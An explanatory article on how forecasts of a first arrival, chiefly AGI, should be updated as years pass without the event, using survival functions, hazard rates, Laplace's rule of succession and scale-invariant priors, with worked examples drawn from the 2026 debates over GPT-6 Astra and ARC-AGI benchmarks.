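# Updating a forecast of when something will happen as years pass without it

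## What a year without the event does to a forecast

A forecast of an arrival time estimates when something will first happen, such as a fusion plant selling electricity, the proof of an old conjecture, or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people. Nobody can name such a date with much confidence, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates. That spread has to change as time passes, even if no news arrives. Someone who put 10% on 2026 and reaches New Year's Day 2027 without the event has to reassign that 10%. The rules for doing this are old and need only basic probability. Actuaries apply them to deaths, where they are called survival analysis, and engineers apply them to breakdowns, where they are called reliability theory. They work just as well for first arrivals.

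### A forecast as a spread over dates

The arrival time is the date on which the event first happens. F(t) is the chance that it has happened by date t, and the survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the chance that it has not.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord groups Kokotajlo's probabilities by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 25 years. Ord argues that naming any one year hides most of this spread, and that listeners tend to treat a named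 year as the point after which they may complain.

The other quantity a forecaster needs is the hazard rate. Rocke (2024), in *Basic Quantities and Models*, defines it as the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened so far. In NIST's *Repairable systems, non-repairable populations and lifetime distribution models*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards agency, the comparison is with a speedometer: 45 miles an hour is the rate at this instant, and the next instant may differ. (In reliability work a "failure" is the event itself, a part that breaks. Forecasters of inventions use the word the other way round, for a year in which the event did not come.)

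For whole periods instead of instants, lecture notes such as Stanford University's *Survival analysis* give a simple recipe. Divide the period's probability by all the probability that remains at its start. Kokotajlo's forecast then looks like this:

| Term ending | Probability given to the term | Chance of no arrival before it starts | Hazard for the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% |
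| January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% |
| January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% |

Kokotajlo gives the third term less than half the probability of the first (second column). But if the world reaches the third term without such AI, his forecast implies a higher chance of arrival in that term than he gives the present one (last column).

One can also go back the other way. Breheny, in *Survival Data Analysis*, gives the rule: the probability of arrival in a period is its hazard multiplied by the chance of getting through each earlier period without the event. For the third term that is 0.35 × 0.72 × 0.51, which returns the 13%. When time runs smoothly, the product becomes an exponential. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes survival as decaying exponentially in the area under the hazard curve:

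S(t) = exp(−area under the hazard curve up to t)

So a forecaster who has stated either curve has stated both.

### Delete the past and rescale

Suppose date s arrives and the event has not happened. The forecaster's probabilities before taking this into account are the prior, and the probabilities they should hold afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each candidate date's prior probability by the chance of seeing what the forecaster has seen if that date were the true one, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

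Here the arithmetic is unusually easy. If the true date lay before s, an uneventful s would be impossible, so every earlier date gets multiplied by 0. If the true date lies after s, an uneventful s was certain, so every later date gets multiplied by 1. What survives adds up to 1 − F(s), and dividing by that restores the total. The chance of arrival by a later date t is then the probability that lay between s and t, divided by what is left:

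P(by t | not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The vertical bar means "given". The same quantity can be written as 1 − S(t)/S(s). *On Lorden's Inequality and Renewal-Type Processes with Dependent Inter-renewal Times* (2025), a paper on recurring events, uses this form for the chance of another event soon when the time since the last one is known.

Suppose the AI in Kokotajlo's forecast has not arrived by January 2029. His 35% for arrival in the next four years becomes 49%, his 13% for the four years after that becomes 18%, and his 24% for no arrival by January 2037 becomes 33%. The chance of arrival by January 2037 therefore drops from 76% to 67%. The median moves from 2030 to just past January 2033, which is about four years away, as 2030 was when Ord wrote. Kokotajlo could keep exactly the same opinions for three years and still be answering "about four years" at the end. An outsider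 would think he kept pushing his forecast back, though he had only done the division above.

Rescaling leaves the odds between any two remaining dates unchanged. If 2035 was twice as likely as 2045 before the update, it still is afterward. Updating every January for ten years gives the same forecast as updating once at the end, so a forecaster who gets different answers has made a mistake. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to a forecasting method by the researcher Tom Davidson, calculates the chance of AGI by 2036 in yearly steps. It multiplies together the chances of no AGI in each year, given none before it, and subtracts the product from 1.

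The starting date is therefore part of the forecast, though forecasters often leave it out. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson gives central estimates of 8% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and explains in a note that he has dropped the words "given no AGI by 2020" for brevity. He also remarks that his "prior" is technically a posterior, since it already accounts for the failure to develop AGI by 2020. It can still serve as the prior when updating on later years. If 2036 passes without AGI, the 20% will be out of date, and the probability of AGI by 2100 becomes (20 − 8)/(100 − 8), or about 13%.

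The formula assumes that the forecaster has learned only that the event did not happen. In practice, forecasters also get other news during the year, such as a successful prototype or a cancelled programme, and need to update on that too.

### The chance by a deadline and the chance in the next period

In 2020 a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The year 2030 passes without it. The chance by 2040 is now

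(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%

The forecaster's chance of the event by 2040 has fallen 17 points, from 60% to 43%, so the forecast has become more pessimistic by that measure. But 43% is also the chance for the coming decade, which is 13 points higher than the 30% the forecaster gave to the ten years from 2020, so by that measure the forecast has become more optimistic. Both comparisons are correct because the first uses a fixed deadline and the second uses a ten-year window that moves forward with the forecaster.

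Some forecasters mistakenly keep saying 60% by 2040, which ignores the decade that passed without the event. Others say 30%, the probability they gave the 2030s in 2020, which leaves another 30% on years that have already passed. A critic may correctly compute 43% and then accuse the forecaster of growing bolder after being wrong. But the 2020 forecast already implied 43% if the event didn't happen by 2030, so asking in advance "if not by 2030, then when?" is a good test of whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent.

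Waiting alone can never raise the chance that the event happens by a fixed deadline. If F(s) and F(t) are the original probabilities of arrival by the current date s and the deadline t, the chance falls by F(s) × (1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(s)), which here is 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.7, or 17 points. The fall is zero only when the forecaster had put no probability on the years that have passed or was already certain of arrival by the deadline. Someone certain of arrival by 2040 stays certain until then, even as the years pass without it.

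The chance in the next period, by contrast, can rise, fall or stay the same. It would have stayed at 30% if the forecaster had said 51% by 2040, since the 21 points added after 2030 are 30% of the 70 that remained. With 45% by 2040, it would have dropped to 21%. A forecaster who says "30% by 2030, 60% by 2040" may therefore not notice that this implies the event becomes more likely per decade the longer it goes without happening.

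NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump that runs 800 hours a year. Under its model of wear, about 30% of pumps fail within five years and 63% within ten, so a pump that has lasted five years has a 48% chance of failing in the next five. Because pumps wear out, an owner can consistently estimate a 30% chance of failure in the first five years and, if the pump survives, 48% in the next five. A forecaster who uses similar numbers for an invention should be able to say what makes it more likely over time, perhaps growing budgets or a run of sub-problems solved one after another.

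### Rising, flat and falling hazards

Three toy cases show what a forecaster can learn from years without the event. In each, the chance of the event in year 1 is one in six.

In the flat case, someone rolls a six-sided die each year, and the event happens when a six comes up. In the rising case, six cards lie face down, one of them an ace. Someone turns over one card a year, and the event happens when the ace appears. In the falling case, someone rolls a six-sided die for the first three years and a twelve-sided die after that, and the event again happens on a six. In all three cases, suppose the first three years pass without the event.

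| Case | Chance in year 4 | Average wait, seen from the start | Average further wait after three empty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (one die) | 1 in 6 | 6 years | 6 years |
| Rising (six cards) | 1 in 3 | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| Falling (second die has twelve sides) | 1 in 12 | about 9.5 years | 12 years |

If the hazard is flat and known, the forecaster learns nothing about the future from the three years without the event, so the expected remaining wait stays the same. Ord calls such a process memoryless and gives the example of a radioactive particle. A rising hazard makes the expected remaining wait shorter than it was at the start, and a falling hazard makes it longer. In all three cases, each empty year moves the expected arrival date later. In the card game, the average wait has shrunk from 3.5 years to 2, but the average arrival date has moved from year 3.5 to year 5.

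Real hazards take all of these shapes. Lindqvist (2020), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, uses mortality tables to put the yearly hazard of death for Norwegian men at 0.00033 at age 22 and 0.0199 at age 72, about sixty times higher. NIST describes a "bathtub" pattern in many products, in which the hazard starts high, falls over the first weeks or months as defective units break, stays flat for a long time, then rises as materials wear out. For extreme events that come in bursts, *Statistical Inference for inter-arrival times of extreme events in bursty time series* (2018) uses a waiting-time model with a falling hazard, so the likely date of the next event moves further away as a quiet spell lengthens. Ord adds a case that is especially important for inventions, in which the hazard is constant but unknown. It looks to the forecaster like a falling hazard because each year without the event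 makes the higher rates less likely.

The Norwegian figures rest on a great many deaths, but a forecaster of a first arrival has no past cases to use, which is the weak point of every method of this kind. NIST warns engineers that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures they have seen, so a test in which 5 out of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do. With no occurrences to count, the forecaster has to base the shape of the hazard on something other than the event's own record. If two forecasters assume different shapes, the same decade without the event can lead one to raise the chance for the next decade and the other to lower it.

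### What the update needs

This update requires a checkable event, a prior, and a choice of what counts as an opportunity for the event to happen.

The event has to be checkable because the update depends on knowing that it has not happened by time s. Rodríguez's *Survival Models* bases the subject on the waiting time until "a well-defined event", and AGI is not obviously one. Davidson's definition requires AI to match people at virtually any cognitive task for no more than a person would cost, while Kokotajlo's requires it to match the top experts and has no cost condition. AI could meet one definition in a year when it doesn't meet the other, so a forecaster who switches between them will remove probability that should have stayed.

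The prior has to cover the years beyond the first deadline. A forecast of "30% by 2030" doesn't specify how the other 70% is distributed, so if 2030 passes without the event, the forecast gives no probability for any later year. Many public forecasts give only one year, or one chance by one year, and nobody can update them without inventing the rest.

Opportunities are the easiest of the three to overlook, because each passing year seems to count as one. The forecaster who put 30% on the 2020s presumably assumed that people would keep working on the problem. If every laboratory had shut for eight of those ten years, the forecaster would still have to rule out the 2020s, but the decade without the event would be weak evidence that the problem is hard, and the original probabilities for the 2030s would need rethinking. Davidson tries measuring opportunities in calendar years, researcher-years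 and growth in the computing power used to train AI systems, and his probability of AGI by 2036 changes with the unit.

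## Decide what counts as the event, and check that it has not happened

The update described so far multiplies the probability of every past date by 0. That is correct only if the forecaster knows that the event did not happen on any of those dates. Usually the forecaster is relying on someone else's observation that it has not happened, which can be wrong.

For some events, there is little risk of being wrong about whether they have happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture. The proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Forecasters can use the computer check to settle whether the hypothesis has been proved.

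Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk posted that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. He named no model and offered no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. (Driverless taxis do already carry passengers in some places.) LeCun did not dispute the proof. He and Musk disagreed about what "superintelligence" covers, so a forecaster could not have learned from either of them whether it had arrived.

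### The AI effect

AI researchers have complained for decades that once a program solves a problem, people stop regarding the problem as a sign of intelligence. In *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called this an "odd paradox" that leaves researchers with only the problems they have not solved. Others call it the AI effect.

The best-known version of this idea comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, whom people usually quote as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In his *CV*, Tesler gives his actual words, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is a joke about a label for a branch of computing, but Tesler was describing how people see themselves. He explains that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe to be unique to it, so anything a machine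 or an animal can do must be something else. If everyone reasoned that way, a forecast of "machine intelligence" could never come true, however good the machines became.

Chess is the usual example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics answered that it had won by brute-force search without understanding anything. This can be read as moving the goalposts or as learning something about chess. Newell and his colleagues valued chess because they expected that a machine that played it well would need abilities useful for much else. Deep Blue could do nothing else, so playing chess well was weaker evidence of general ability than they had thought, and in this case the critics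 seem right.

The two readings lead to different predictions, which helps in judging newer cases. If a test measured less than people thought, a machine that passes it should be visibly bad at the things the test was supposed to stand for. If people are only defending their own uniqueness, they will reject the test even when the machine is good at those things.

Changing the meaning of a word is not cheating in itself. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a colleague who was impressed by the new language models but still thought them clearly not intelligent, and argues that conventional usage determines what "intelligent" means. That is fair for conversation, but a forecaster who gave a probability under the usage of 2015 has to check the outcome under the same usage. Otherwise, the forecast no longer refers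 to a specific event.

### How much a doubtful "not yet" is worth

Let S again be the chance that the event has not happened by now, and let d be the chance that, if it had happened, people would not acknowledge it. The forecaster can hear "not yet" in two ways. Either the event has not happened, with probability S, or it has happened and nobody acknowledges it, with probability (1 − S) × d. So

P("not yet") = S + (1 − S)d

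If a hypothesis implies that AGI should have come early, the chance under it that AGI has not yet arrived, S, might be only 0.1. If every arrival is noticed, the chance of hearing "not yet" is also 0.1, and hearing it counts heavily against the hypothesis. If an arrival has a 0.3 chance of going unnoticed (d = 0.3), the chance of hearing "not yet" is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the same report counts much less.

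How much less depends on the rival hypothesis. Suppose that on a slow hypothesis S is 0.9, and that the forecaster starts out giving the fast and slow hypotheses 50% each:

| d | Chance of "not yet" if fast | Chance of "not yet" if slow | Belief in fast after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 40% |
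| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

In the last row people would say "not yet" whatever had happened, so the forecaster learns nothing from hearing it.

The same correction applies to a forecast spread over dates. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each past date by d instead of 0, then rescales. The earlier forecast gave the event a 30% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If d = 0.3 and the event does not appear to have happened by 2030, 9 points remain on the 2020s, 30 on the 2030s and 40 on later years, for a total of 79. The chance of arrival by 2040 is then 39/79, or 49%, compared with 43% under the simple formula. About 11 points of that 49 are the chance that the event has already happened.

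Using a single value of d is a simplification, because recognition takes time. An arrival in 2010 would almost certainly have been noticed by now, but one last month could easily have been missed. If a forecaster had put 10% on each of the last two years, and sets d at 0.1 for the older year and 0.6 for the newer one, they should keep 1 percentage point on the older year and 6 on the newer one before rescaling.

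Vanity about human intelligence is only one reason for d to be above zero. A company may hold a system back from release. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, notes that OpenAI credited a proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, to an internal model more capable than any it had released. Testers may also not have checked for the relevant abilities. The same review identifies several proposed tests of general intelligence that nobody has run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the lack of results does not show that the model would fail them.

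Nobody has measured d for AGI, so a forecaster can only guess at it. Leaving it out amounts to guessing that it is 0, which is probably a worse guess.

### The ARC-AGI tests and GPT-6 Astra

The argument over Astra shows that even with a careful test, it can be hard to establish that AGI has not arrived. ARC Prize, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, publishes the ARC-AGI tests, which are puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its president, Greg Kamradt, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The third version of the test puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions, where it has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these worlds.

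In April 2026 the best models scored below 1% on the third version. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, while scoring above 90% on the first two. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, said that if the line on the chart continued, AI would saturate the third version by the end of the year, as it had the others. On 3 September ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it retains and which tools it can use. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses features of OpenAI's service to preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points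 above its best result in the first. So "AI saturates ARC-AGI-3" had happened by September 2026 if the forecaster meant a model with software fitted to it, but not if the forecaster meant a model in the standard harness.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Kamradt of ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that they lacked the evidence to claim it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the field's claims, called the success impressive but not proof of AGI.

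Some evidence suggests that the bar is moving. The tests have "AGI" in their name, and in the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the foundation presented the new version as such a warning. When the scores came, the foundation said they were not proof of AGI. ARC Prize also says that its benchmarks must advance as AI does, because it wants them to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A series run this way will always contain something that AI fails, until its designers run out of ideas. Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived at that point, when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether that condition had been met.

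The defenders have a better answer than usual. Kamradt says that the foundation stated when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before the score came in, that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports their reason: closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. A test can also serve as a warning without being proof.

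Astra's other results mostly support the defenders too. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the third test in the same harness. If the test reflected general ability, a jump of that size should have shown up elsewhere. But Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, gave Astra 61 points on its general index at launch, the same as Sol, and found that it did worse than Sol on a set of workplace tasks drawn from 44 occupations. However, Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's index, which is built from more than 50 benchmarks.

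Chollet's response is a good model for forecasters. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier. He treated the score as evidence about the hazard rate and still counted AGI as not having happened.

### Declaring arrival too early

Developers and their suppliers make the opposite error when they announce that the event has happened, though it has not under the definition people had in mind. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Brockman, speaking for himself, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Semafor had reported in the spring that Huang was already saying AGI existed, when the best models scored below 1%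 on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim in the GPT-6 Astra launch materials to have met this definition. OpenAI also reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of paid work, according to an October report by EconoTimes (2026). That result would have been the most relevant number for the company's definition.

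Some people who say that AGI has arrived explain what they mean by it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says that AI has reached the first of the research firm's four stages of AGI, a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester had written that description as a forecast for between 2026 and 2030, so it did not lower its bar after seeing Astra, but that bar is much lower than matching people at virtually any cognitive task. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* compares this verdict with AGI Society's view that the published evidence does not yet support the claim, and attributes the difference largely to the criteria. A headline that says "AGI has arrived" leaves out these criteria. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted as its use spread beyond technical papers.

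The calculation for false alarms is similar to the earlier one. Let e be the chance that someone announces an arrival when none has occurred. If S is 0.9, d is 0.3 and e is 0.1, the probability of a true announcement is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and that of a false one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so an announcement is right 44% of the time. If the speaker has much to gain from the claim, e might be 0.5, and an announcement would then be right only 13% of the time. To judge e, a forecaster should ask what the same person would have said if the system had been a little worse.

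### Metaculus and its two definitions

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, tries to avoid these arguments by writing the tests into the question. It runs two well-known questions on when a general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced.

The easier question concerns "weakly general" AI. A single system must pass a form of Turing test by conversing so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. It must also score at least 90% on a test of using common sense to work out what pronouns refer to, match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The harder question requires success in a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify the machine, high scores on tests of broad knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a complicated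 model car.

These criteria leave much less room for anyone to change the standard later, but they reflect what looked difficult when people wrote them. A very capable system could fail the easier question because nobody had tried to get it to play an old video game. The words "tested" and "publicly announced" make the announcement part of the event, so an unreleased system does not count, and the arrival time is later than the date on which the ability first existed. A forecaster who uses a Metaculus median as a date for the ability itself will tend to place it too late.

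In 2020 the median forecast for the harder question was about fifty years away, but by the end of 2024 it had moved to the early 2030s. Years without the event only push a median date later, so forecasters must have been responding to news or reading the criteria more generously. We can't tell which from the median alone.

### Events that would leave nobody to report them

A different problem arises when the event could kill the people who keep the record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named it in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), a paper on disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Suppose a disaster had probability P of striking in some past period, and probability Q of leaving no observers if it did. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share that includes the disaster is P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.9, that is 9%. Survivors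 who used that share as their estimate of P would put the risk more than five times too low.

Critics reply that survival is itself evidence, because if the disaster were likely, probably nobody would be here to ask about it. In the philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad, a prisoner whom fifty marksmen have all missed could not have observed being killed, yet has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. On this view, the forecaster multiplies by S as usual. On the opposing view, the forecaster considers only histories with survivors, so for an event that always kills everyone, "not yet" is certain and carries no information. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, which is about how to reason about one's own existence. It makes no difference to forecasts about a fusion plant, but it matters for AGI to the extent that the forecaster thinks its arrival would quickly be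 fatal. Such a forecaster should report the answer both ways.

### Fixing the event in advance

Most of the problems above come from waiting until the result is known to decide what counts as the event. A forecaster can avoid them by writing down a few things at the start.

1. State criteria that a stranger could check. For an AI system these include the tasks, the required score, the cost, the amount of human help allowed, and whether special software around the model counts. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did something like this when they listed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.
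2. Name a judge who gains nothing from either answer, and say what happens if the judge cannot decide.
3. Set the date on which the judge will look, and stay with the original wording on that date even if it has come to seem naive.
4. Write down d and e, however rough, before the date arrives.

People will go on using different definitions, so each definition needs its own forecast, with its own prior and survival function. The verdicts below all come from autumn 2026. The third is from One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, in which Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, states his definition before he judges a new Claude model.

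| What has to arrive | System judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any skill a person can acquire, acquired as efficiently (ARC Prize) | GPT-6 Astra | Not claimed |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy (OpenAI's Charter) | GPT-6 Astra | No formal claim |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer (One Useful Thing) | Claude Fable 5.2 | "Almost" |
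| Effective within a specific domain, under close supervision (Forrester) | GPT-6 Astra | Arrived |

If one definition is strictly harder to meet than another, it cannot be more likely to be met by any given date. Someone who gives OpenAI's definition a 40% chance of being met by 2030 and an easier version of it 35% has made a mistake. When the easier event happens, the forecaster stops forecasting it but continues to forecast the harder one, updating that forecast based on how early or late the easier event came.

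A forecaster who decides that the original definition of the event was poor can adopt a new one, but should then make a new forecast, with a new prior and its own date from which to count failures (the regime start-time). The old forecast stays open until its judge has ruled on it.

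## Turn a count of failed years into a probability: Laplace's rule of succession

Once a forecaster has defined the event and chosen when to start counting, the only evidence may be the number of trials, n, that have passed without it. A trial is one opportunity for the event, such as a year, and a trial without the event is a failure. In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn this count into a probability when the forecaster knows nothing else. By his rule of succession, after n failures in a row, the chance that the event happens on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

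### Where the formula comes from

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that the forecaster has no idea what p is. He represented this ignorance with a uniform prior, under which p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. He derived the rule with calculus, but it also follows from a simple argument about ordering.

Suppose the chance of success, p, is a random number between 0 and 1. Each trial draws another such number and succeeds if it falls below p. After n failures, all n trial numbers are above p, so p is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers drawn. The next trial succeeds if its number is lower still, making it the lowest of n + 2. Each of the n + 2 numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, and the order of the earlier ones doesn't affect where a new one ranks, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

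The same argument covers a run of m further trials. They all fail if p remains the lowest of n + m + 1 numbers, which has a chance of 1/(n + m + 1) at the outset. The chance that p is the lowest of the first n + 1 is 1/(n + 1). Dividing one by the other gives

P(no success in the next m trials | n failures) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Setting m to n + 1 makes this one half. After 9 failures, for example, there is an even chance of success within the next 10 trials.

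With no successes so far, the chance of success is 1/2 on the first trial, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. The chance falls even though p never changes, as in Ord's case of a constant but unknown hazard.

One way to remember the rule is to add two imagined trials, a success and a failure, to the real ones and take the fraction of successes. After n failures and no successes, that fraction is 1/(n + 2). Forecasters call the imagined success a virtual success. Without it, the estimated probability of anything that had never happened would be zero.

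### AGI since 1956

Davidson applied the rule to AGI, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. After 64 failed years, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of no AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 65/81, so the chance of AGI by then is about 20%.

If 2026 ends without AGI, the count of failed years will be 70, and the chance of AGI in 2027 will be 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance that all ten years from 2027 through 2036 fail will be 71/81, which leaves a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. A forecaster could also get this 12% by taking the 2020 forecast, removing the years that have passed, and rescaling the rest. Under Laplace's rule, the chance for a moving window also falls with every failed year, though by less. It will be 18% for the next 16 years, compared with 20% for the 16 years from 2020.

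### Half the probability in the first year

Davidson presents the 20% as a calculation to improve on, because the rule's early probabilities are far too high. With no failures yet, it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Someone using it in 1956 would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, as anyone in 1956 could have known.

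Even after seventy failures, Laplace's rule gives too high a probability of success next year. Its estimate is based only on those failures, but a forecaster also has reason to think such projects usually take a long time. Davidson addresses this by using the record of comparable projects to set a lower first-trial probability.

The early forecasts also depend on how the forecaster divides time into trials. Davidson computes the chance of AGI in the first ten years for three trial lengths. The last column shows the formula's result for the 16 years from 2020.

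| Length of a trial | Chance in the first ten years | Chance by 2036, after 64 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 20% |
| One year | 91% | 20% |
| One month | 99% | 20% |

The choice of time unit hardly affects the probability after 64 years, as long as the unit is short compared with the record. But it matters a lot in the early years of a project, and nobody has a good reason to prefer a year to a month.

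Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use an invented example to trace the fault to the prior. Two seismologists, Ada and Byron, have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and are asked for the chance of another decade without one. Ada treats the decade as one trial and answers 2/3. Byron treats it as ten trials and answers 11/21, or 52%. If they divided the decade into ever shorter trials, the answer would approach 1/2.

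Ada and Byron have the same data and use the same rule, but without noticing it, they started with different beliefs. Each used a uniform prior to express ignorance, Ada about the chance per decade and Byron about the chance per year. Before the record began, Ada's prior gave a quiet first decade a chance of 1/2, while Byron's gave it 1/11.

### Replacing trials with a rate

Sevilla and Erdil therefore drop trials and suppose that events arrive at an unknown average rate, λ, so the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). They want a prior on λ that stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in months or centuries. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ does this, and they call it the scale-invariant prior. It gives the same total weight to rates between one event a year and one a decade as to rates between one a decade and one a century, and so on for every tenfold range.

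There are infinitely many such ranges, so the weights add up to infinity and the prior is not a true probability distribution. This often does no harm, because the total becomes finite once the data are included. If S events occurred in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S).

With no events, S is 0 and the formula gives exactly 1, which would make the event certain never to happen. A long quiet spell counts against high rates, but it does almost nothing against one event per million years, or per billion, and the prior has infinite weight down there. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding a virtual success. Pretending that the event happened once multiplies the weight on each rate by λ, which cancels the 1/λ and leaves a weight of e^(−λT). The total is now finite, and averaging over the rates gives

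P(none in the next t years | none in T years) = 1 / (1 + t/T)

Ada and Byron would both answer 1/2. After 70 years without AGI, the formula gives a 12.5% chance that it arrives in the next ten, almost the same as Laplace's 12.3%. Dividing Laplace's trials into ever shorter ones gives the same formula, and J. Richard Gott derived it by assuming that the moment of observation is not special.

The new formula doesn't depend on the unit of time, but the chances of success it gives young projects are no lower. One year after a project starts, the formula gives it a 95% chance of success within the next 20 years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

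### How much a virtual success is worth

Their second example uses real earthquakes and shows how much one imagined event can change a forecast. Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in February 2010, April 2014 and September 2015. Writing in mid-2022, Sevilla and Erdil use the scale-invariant prior without a virtual success and estimate a 62% chance of another before 2030. Yet they recommend adding a virtual success in every case, for consistency, which would raise the estimate here to 77%. With the last 14 such earthquakes, going back to 1906, the estimates are 56% without the virtual success and 58% with it.

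So an imagined event adds 15 percentage points when there are three real events and 2 when there are 14. A forecast of a first arrival has no real events to count, so the whole estimate depends on the imagined one.

The number of virtual successes and failures can also be changed. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior for an unknown chance that puts more weight near 0 and 1, which amounts to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure instead of one of each. After n failures it gives the next trial a probability of 0.5/(n + 1), about half of Laplace's figure. Davidson finds that switching to Jeffreys's prior lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, estimated as of 2020, from 20% to 11%.

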